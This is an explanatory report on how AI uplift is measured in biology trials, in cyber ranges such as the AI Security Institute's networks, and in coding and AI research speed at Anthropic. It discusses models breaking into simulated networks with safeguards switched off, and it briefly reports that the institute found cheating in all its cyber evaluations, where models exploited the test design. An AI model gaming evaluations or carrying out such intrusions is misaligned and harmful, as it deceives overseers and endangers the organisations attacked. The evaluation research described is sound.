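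One reply is that there are far more novices than experts, so a small gain for each could add up to a larger risk. This depends on how much AI changes each person's chance of success, as well as on the number of people. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts want to cause harm, and AI doubles everyone's chance of success:

| Group | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Extra expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
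| 1,000 novices | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| 10 experts | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

In this invented example, AI doubles both groups' chance of success, but the experts account for most of the added risk. If AI instead raised the novices' chance to 0.2%, they would add 1.9 expected successes and become the larger concern. The multiple alone therefore doesn't show which group adds more risk.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers less protection than people assume, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But fewer than 7% of the same group completed the core workflow, so learning one skill is much easier than learning all of them.

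Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the skill users need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents plan experiments and coordinate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

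Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the novice trial, partly accepts the objection. In an article for METR, he writes that the trial directly covers only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. He considers studies of expert teams essential, but they are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new. Experts also differ greatly in experience. Researchers could deal with this by comparing each expert's work with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten people answering questions, although people may carry what they learn from one task into the next.

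The objection is a good reason not to treat a weak result for novices as reassurance about experts. But novices are still worth testing, because the two groups could pose different risks and AI may help them differently.

### How developers combine the evidence

AI developers cannot run a trial like Hong and colleagues' before every release. Righetti reports that their trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers therefore rely on smaller uplift trials and quicker tests of knowledge and single steps.

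Question sets used to help rule out danger, because a model that scored far below experts was unlikely to provide expert help. Models now outscore experts on most of these sets, so the results can no longer rule it out. But a high score doesn't show that a person could finish the work with the model's help.

Step tests cover more of what happens in a laboratory. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built the benchmark to measure how well AI can help scientists, but the ability to work out why an experiment failed could also help someone with harmful aims. Uplift trials also include the human user, who may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer.

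Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic made that decision without waiting for evidence that a novice could do the laboratory work.

A 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans with AI or with only the internet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans written with AI averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for the others, but none was fully workable. The trial therefore shows substantial uplift when measured by average score and no uplift when measured by the number of fully workable plans.

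No formula turns these results into a level of risk, and averaging them would hide the disagreement between them. A developer has to judge whether an attacker could fix the remaining flaws and carry out the plan, then compare that judgement with the thresholds in its safety framework. A planning trial provides little evidence about the laboratory work, and the only large laboratory trial used models from 2025.

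Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests predict what people can do. Developers would keep using the quick tests for each release and tighten safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. This works only if they can still change the safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back downloaded copies, so it needs the evidence about uplift before publishing.

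## From single hacking exercises to a complete network intrusion

Finished attacks are easier to count in hacking than in biology, where only nine people completed the core workflow in the largest laboratory trial. Evaluators can easily reset a simulated network and let the same model attack it ten or twelve times. Before April 2026, no model had finished the British government's simulated attack on a small company network. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run.

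Cyber evaluators use four main units. The smallest is a self-contained exercise, often called capture the flag, in which a model exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A phase is one stage of an attack, such as researching the target. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to work through from a starting point to a final objective. The fourth unit is the time and money an attacker needs, which can fall even if AI only does what a skilled attacker could already do.

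### Which phases cost attackers the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to connect the first two units to the fourth. They argue that defenders can't learn from a high score on an exercise what they should protect. They asked which phases of an attack are expensive today and could become cheap with AI.

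The analysis started with more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. An instance may be as minor as looking up a publicly reported flaw, so the figure is not a count of attacks. The records appear to come largely from known hacking groups' use of Google's own Gemini models, so groups that prefer other models would be missing.

The researchers used these records and other data on past incidents to choose seven types of attack chain: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. They divided each chain into the same seven phases.

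For 13 major attacks since 2010, ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work, and how much other spending, a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced the time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | Average share of an attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
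|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (carrying out the final aim) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, the cost of the average attack would fall by 18%. Eliminating the cost of both installation and command and control would reduce it by only about 10%.

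The order depends on whether the costs are in percentages or dollars. In dollars, actions on objectives would come first, with an average of $525,000, compared with about $207,000 for weaponisation. But without one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average for actions on objectives falls to $16,500.

The researchers then picked 50 challenges that tested skills needed in the expensive phases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, could run only 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50, or 22%. It solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Averaging the rates for the four difficulty levels would give 43% instead, because the two simplest challenges would count as much as the 28 medium ones. These scores are now outdated, but the pattern across skills shows what the cost estimates add.

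Gemini did best at avoiding detection and similar skills, where it succeeded 40% of the time. It succeeded 6.25% of the time at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues link the first group of skills mainly to installation and to command and control, which are the two cheapest phases of an attack and therefore the least important if judged by cost alone.

However, measuring cost alone probably undervalues stealth. The costs of the phases add up, but an attacker who gets caught halfway may gain nothing from the money already spent. Avoiding detection can make an attack much more likely to succeed without making any phase cheaper. The framework includes success rates among its measures of cost, but the published results don't convert them into dollars, so a defender still has to judge how much money a given score would save an attacker.

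### Steps reached and networks completed

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges in which a series of weaknesses leads from initial access to the attacker's goal. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network where the full attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

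The institute reports both the average number of steps a model reaches and the number of attempts that finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a coarser score by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones. On this scale, an extra step raises a model's score only if it completes a milestone.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

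The gap between those averages comes mostly from the three complete runs. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. From that figure alone, someone would have expected it to finish the network more than 30% of the time, or much less often if they multiplied 73% over several exercises. The exercises test skills separately, so their success rate doesn't show which estimate is better.

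When a model fails to finish a range, the result can mislead readers about which part was hard. Mythos Preview did not finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

### How much warning the step counts gave

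Before April, the number of completed attempts was zero for every model, good or bad. A simple calculation shows how much this could hide. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting past each step, and an attempt ends at the first failure, then

average steps reached = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

and the chance of finishing is *p*³². A model that averages two steps would have a success rate of 67% per step and would finish about one attempt in 430,000. A model that averages 16 would have a success rate of 95.3% per step and finish about one in five. Ten attempts would probably produce no completions from the first model, and could easily produce none from the second.

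| Model | Average steps | Completions predicted by the formula | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The step count was therefore useful as a warning, because anyone who applied this formula to the Opus 4.6 result would have expected some model to finish soon, and might have wondered why none had. The formula overestimates completions for both models, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than the rest. With only ten attempts per model, chance could also explain the difference. If Opus 4.6 had a 22% chance of finishing each attempt, it would still fail all ten about 9% of the time.

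A step count gives less warning if the steps differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose that 31 steps are trivial and one in the middle is impossible for current models. Those models would all average about half the steps, and the average would not rise until a new model could complete the hard one. Evaluators can check for this by looking at whether failed attempts end at the same step.

The amount of computing also affects the count. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing brought a similar gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off. Zero completions with little computing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the attack.

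By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

### A trend in small exercises that was too slow

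The institute also made a forecast from its single exercises, which it uses to estimate time horizons, as METR does. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would multiply by 2.8 at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

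The exercises had also become too easy to show how far ahead the new models were. Only six took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The ranges allowed up to 100 million. The AI Security Institute keeps the lower limit on the exercises because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

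The two units were therefore useful at different times. Single exercises were useful for ranking models when none could complete the full network intrusion, but they stopped distinguishing between the best models at about the time some began to complete it.

### The hardest network, December 2026

After April, the institute built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed the network's security design and that it had no intentionally planted route in. The models had to find out whether an attack was possible, as well as carry one out.

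OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. For 11 out of 11, it starts at about 72%. Even these lower bounds are far above anything models achieved in April on a much weaker network.

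The cost fell between the two models even though their success rates were the same. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The newer model succeeds no more often than the older one, but it is about 2.6 times as cost-efficient. Once a model succeeds nearly every time, cost and time are the only measures here that can still show improvement.

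The widely reported "five hours" and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Some news reports compared this with the five months the institute spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

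#### What the models did not have to overcome

The institute tested both models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Someone who stole one of the models, or found a reliable way around the safeguards, would be working under conditions closer to those of the test.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test therefore did not cover a complete intrusion from the outside, much as the laboratory trial gave participants ingredients that a real attacker would have to make. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

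Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. This could matter a great deal in a long attack, because a model with a perfect score when there are no defenders could still score low against them. Suppose that each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, which then shut the attacker out. A model that otherwise never failed would finish only 19% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a model that knew about the team might act more cautiously.

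The models had no internet access, which made the test harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

Completed runs also need checking. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On a range with no planned route, an evaluator can't check a success against a list of expected steps, so they have to decide whether the model attacked the simulated company or exploited the test's design.

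### Did earlier results predict the jump?

The step counts on The Last Ones suggested that a model would soon finish that range, but they were much less informative about Zero Energy. The designers of The Last Ones built in every step of the attack chain, and the step count shows how far along it a model gets. In Zero Energy, the newer range, the model has to discover a chain, and there is no agreed list of steps to count.

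The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to last much longer. The forecasts were wrong in the same direction as the earlier trend for single exercises, so the choice of unit was not the only problem.

Tests by the security company Irregular show more clearly how the two generations of OpenAI model differed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three units: single challenges, complete attack scenarios, and flaws in real software and hardware. The last row of the table adds the institute's result.

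| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

On Irregular's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, Sol, which had a success rate of 27%. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero for Sol to 100% for Astra. An evaluator who had only Sol's Zero Energy result would have had no reason to expect the next model to succeed. Sol's result on the scenarios showed that it could already complete some whole attacks, but not how soon a later model would succeed against a particular network.

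GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 single challenges (91%) at least once. This figure is not comparable with the 59%, which is an average over attempts.

Partial scores are therefore most useful as a warning that a score of zero may not last. They are a poor guide to when it will rise, and none of these results would have justified forecasting 100% on the institute's hardest range by December.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

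An intrusion usually requires an attacker to find a flaw and then exploit it, and AI can improve at one faster than the other. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI concluded that the model showed a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

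A headline about "cyber capability" could be based on either result. Part of the difficulty is that exploiting flaws is easier to score than finding them. An evaluator can give a model a known flaw and see whether the attack works. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in a large piece of real software, so an evaluator can't calculate what share of them a model has found.

Counting reports doesn't solve this, because some describe harmless or already known problems. Suppose one model reports 100 flaws and another reports 20, and each model's reports include 10 flaws that are new and serious. The first model looks five times as good if the unit is a report, but the two look equally good if the unit is a new and serious flaw. If each report takes someone an hour to check, the second model is five times as efficient.

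Epoch AI's conclusion applies to a model from April, and later models have also improved at discovery. Irregular's tests on real systems involve finding unknown flaws, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the hardest, where both scored zero. Zero Energy also required models to find a route nobody had planted. But one simulated network is a narrow test of discovery, and the models needed only one working route, whereas a software company securing its product has to find as many flaws as it can.

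### A model or a whole system

All of these scores also depend on the software that gives the model tools and tracks its work. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap.

The headline "one model in 18" therefore described models running in a particular setup. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system, including the model's tools and how freely it can act. This seems right for estimating what an attacker could do, since attackers can choose their own software. Comparing the models themselves still requires keeping that software the same.

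The cost of a finished attack also depends on what is included. The AI Security Institute used AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. The whole project, which compared several models, used less than £1,000 in tokens. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who doesn't know in advance which model will succeed. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

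Failed attempts add to the cost too. With 3 completions in 10 attempts, each completion costs as much as 3.3 attempts on average. This assumes the attacker can keep trying, which is reasonable in a simulation but less reasonable against a company that notices the first failure.

Attacks on real organisations suggest that cost already matters more than the ability to beat a well-protected network. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools did not let attackers do anything they couldn't do without them. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly through inexpensive models that anyone can download. A count of completed intrusions on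 the hardest range would not show that change, because the organisations most at risk from it are those that have neglected basic security.

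## From faster coding to faster software releases and AI research

AI has also cut the time and cost of programming. Researchers have measured the effect at several levels, by counting lines of code, timing developers on single tasks, counting released products and, at Anthropic, estimating the pace of AI research. Within a single study or company, the gain usually shrinks as the unit of analysis gets larger.

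A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code. A pull request is a proposal to add such changes to the shared version, usually after a review. A release is a version that developers publish for users.

### How long a task takes

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now of historical interest.

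The follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

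Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, so the developer works 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will measure no effect.

Time saved is also not the same as value added. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to build a small tool in an hour instead of a day works much faster, but might not have thought the tool worth building without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt recommends correcting for such low-value tasks. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any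 group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning those accepted into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there and found that output had roughly doubled by April 2026. The records support several different headlines:

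| What the headline counts | Change |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 times |
| Merged pull requests per engineer | 2.31 times |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Estimated effect of AI on a developer's pull requests | 1.46 times |

The first figure is the highest partly because the company had more active developers by the end. The last is meant to isolate the effect of AI. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone. This could include some real effects of AI, such as those of automated code review, which reached all developers at about the same time.

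Two other methods compared new users only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI. They gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. All these estimates use the same unit, so the difference between 2.09 and 1.46 comes from how much of the increase the researchers attribute to AI.

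The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. In the researchers' model, lines changed per developer grew about 2.2 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests. Developers also added more features and bug fixes, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that people did more work, but they don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

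The extra pull requests also needed reviewing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring about quality, though some problems take longer to appear.

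Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so spending per pull request rose roughly twelvefold.

Other companies would probably gain less. This one set no limits on AI spending, and He and colleagues describe its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

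### From written code to software that people use

A merged pull request is still only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who used AI with similar developers who didn't. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

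Much less of the gain reached users. MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The trade publication LeadDev instead puts the increase in releases at 20%, and it also gives figures for two more units.

| Unit | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

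A 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines of code, and a 180% increase means 2.8 times as many commits. If both figures describe the same developers, the average commit became about three times as long. A company that measured its output in lines of code could accurately report an eightfold increase when its releases had risen by about a quarter.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but no matching rise in downloads or user reviews and no increase in total usage. The new apps may still be useful. Total usage depends on demand as well as on what developers produce, and because people have limited time for apps, a better one may replace another without raising the total.

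The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by US developers on GitHub, but that code contributions rose by only 3.6%. Most of the AI-written code presumably replaced code that people would otherwise have written. The study covers the years up to 2024, before autonomous agents became common.

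The need for review may partly explain why software releases speed up less than coding does. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a few tasks from its first trial, the code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Current agents are much better, but someone still has to decide whether a change is good enough to release.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have a formula for the effect of speeding up one part of a job. It comes from an argument that Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with several processors:

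*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, five of them coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the job takes 5.5 hours, so the job is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding becomes instant, the other five hours remain, so the job is only twice as fast.

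| Share of the work that gets faster | That part is 2 times faster | That part is 10 times faster | That part is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Doubling the speed of 90% of the work saves as much time as making half of the work ten times faster. The range of tasks AI helps with can therefore matter as much as how much it helps with each.

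Coding's share of the time must be measured before the speed-up. In the ten-hour example, coding takes up only 9% of the time once AI is doing it. Using that 9% in the formula would imply that the tenfold gain in coding made the whole job only 1.09 times faster, when the correct figure is 1.8.

Amdahl's law is also a special case of a formula that economists use for inputs that depend on each other. They describe the dependence with an elasticity of substitution, which is lower when one input is a worse replacement for the other. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 between AI and human effort, which implies a tighter limit. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the formula is

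output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1. Even with unlimited AI effort, output would rise by only 26% unless people did more too. This is close to the observed rise in releases, but it would change with different weights.

#### What the law leaves out

The formula holds only if people keep doing the same job in the same way. Faster coding can change the method, since a team that once debated which of two designs to build can now build both and compare them. It can also make the rest of the work take longer, as it did for reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied.

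When developers work on several tasks at once, the speedup on each task can understate the increase in their output. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. With an AI agent, it takes half an hour of the developer's attention and an hour and a half of waiting, so each task is finished 1.5 times as fast. But a developer who starts other tasks while waiting could finish one every half hour, or six times as many as before. In METR's second trial, developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

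AI can also take over other steps. If coding is half of the original work and becomes ten times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster. If testing and review, which take up another 30%, also become ten times faster, the overall speedup rises to 3.6 times. The limit of 2 applies only when coding alone gets faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work back from code output to the speed of research. If coding used to be half of an engineer's job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means something else changed too. AI may have sped up the other half, or engineers may be shipping longer code and code they wouldn't previously have thought worth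 writing. Only the first would be a reason to expect much faster research.

### How METR measured AI research at Anthropic

To estimate the pace of research directly, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

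The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the next year, the new pace would be 1.9 times the old one. Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year, but this would not mean that its models had become twice as capable.

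The result of 1.9 depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the alternatives below. The figure of about 1.7, from before Anthropic's newest internal models were available, appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
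|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR suggests that the figure may be lower with all developers' models because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR estimates about 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

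The index alone would not justify much confidence in a doubling. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors, including most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders can check the argument from the index but not the stronger case that METR believes it has.

#### Why this is not doubled progress in everything

A well-specified task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can check. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks because these are easy to grade. Easy grading also means developers can train models on these tasks, so models could improve faster on them than on work with less obvious standards, such as choosing a research question or deciding what a client needs.

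*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. METR had much less evidence about such work, and did not find that progress there was slower. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but does not mention the kind of task.

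The index also doesn't show what caused the change. Anthropic itself argues that public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

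### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling progress may require a much larger gain for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works back from the doubling to the gain it would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for models to improve twice as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

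Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

progress in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling progress without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports by Anthropic staff put their own gain at about 12 times.

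The same company can therefore produce eight times as much code, have researchers who feel 12 times as productive, and improve its models twice as fast. Cotra's calculation shows that the staff reports and METR's estimate are compatible, but the closeness of 10 and 12 is weak evidence for either figure. Her result depends heavily on how much experiments matter, and METR's trial with developers showed how wrong such self-reports can be.

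The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments stays on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power when its researchers become more productive. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, doubling computing alone by 1.37, and doubling both by 2. Once he allows for the extra computing power, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half.

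METR ruled out an objection about computing power for training, but Tadepalli's objection is a different one. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI could still be an indirect cause of the acceleration, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. But a company with the same AI and no extra computing power would accelerate less, and a single percentage for AI's share doesn't show this.

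### A threshold that Anthropic met on expected acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

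Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

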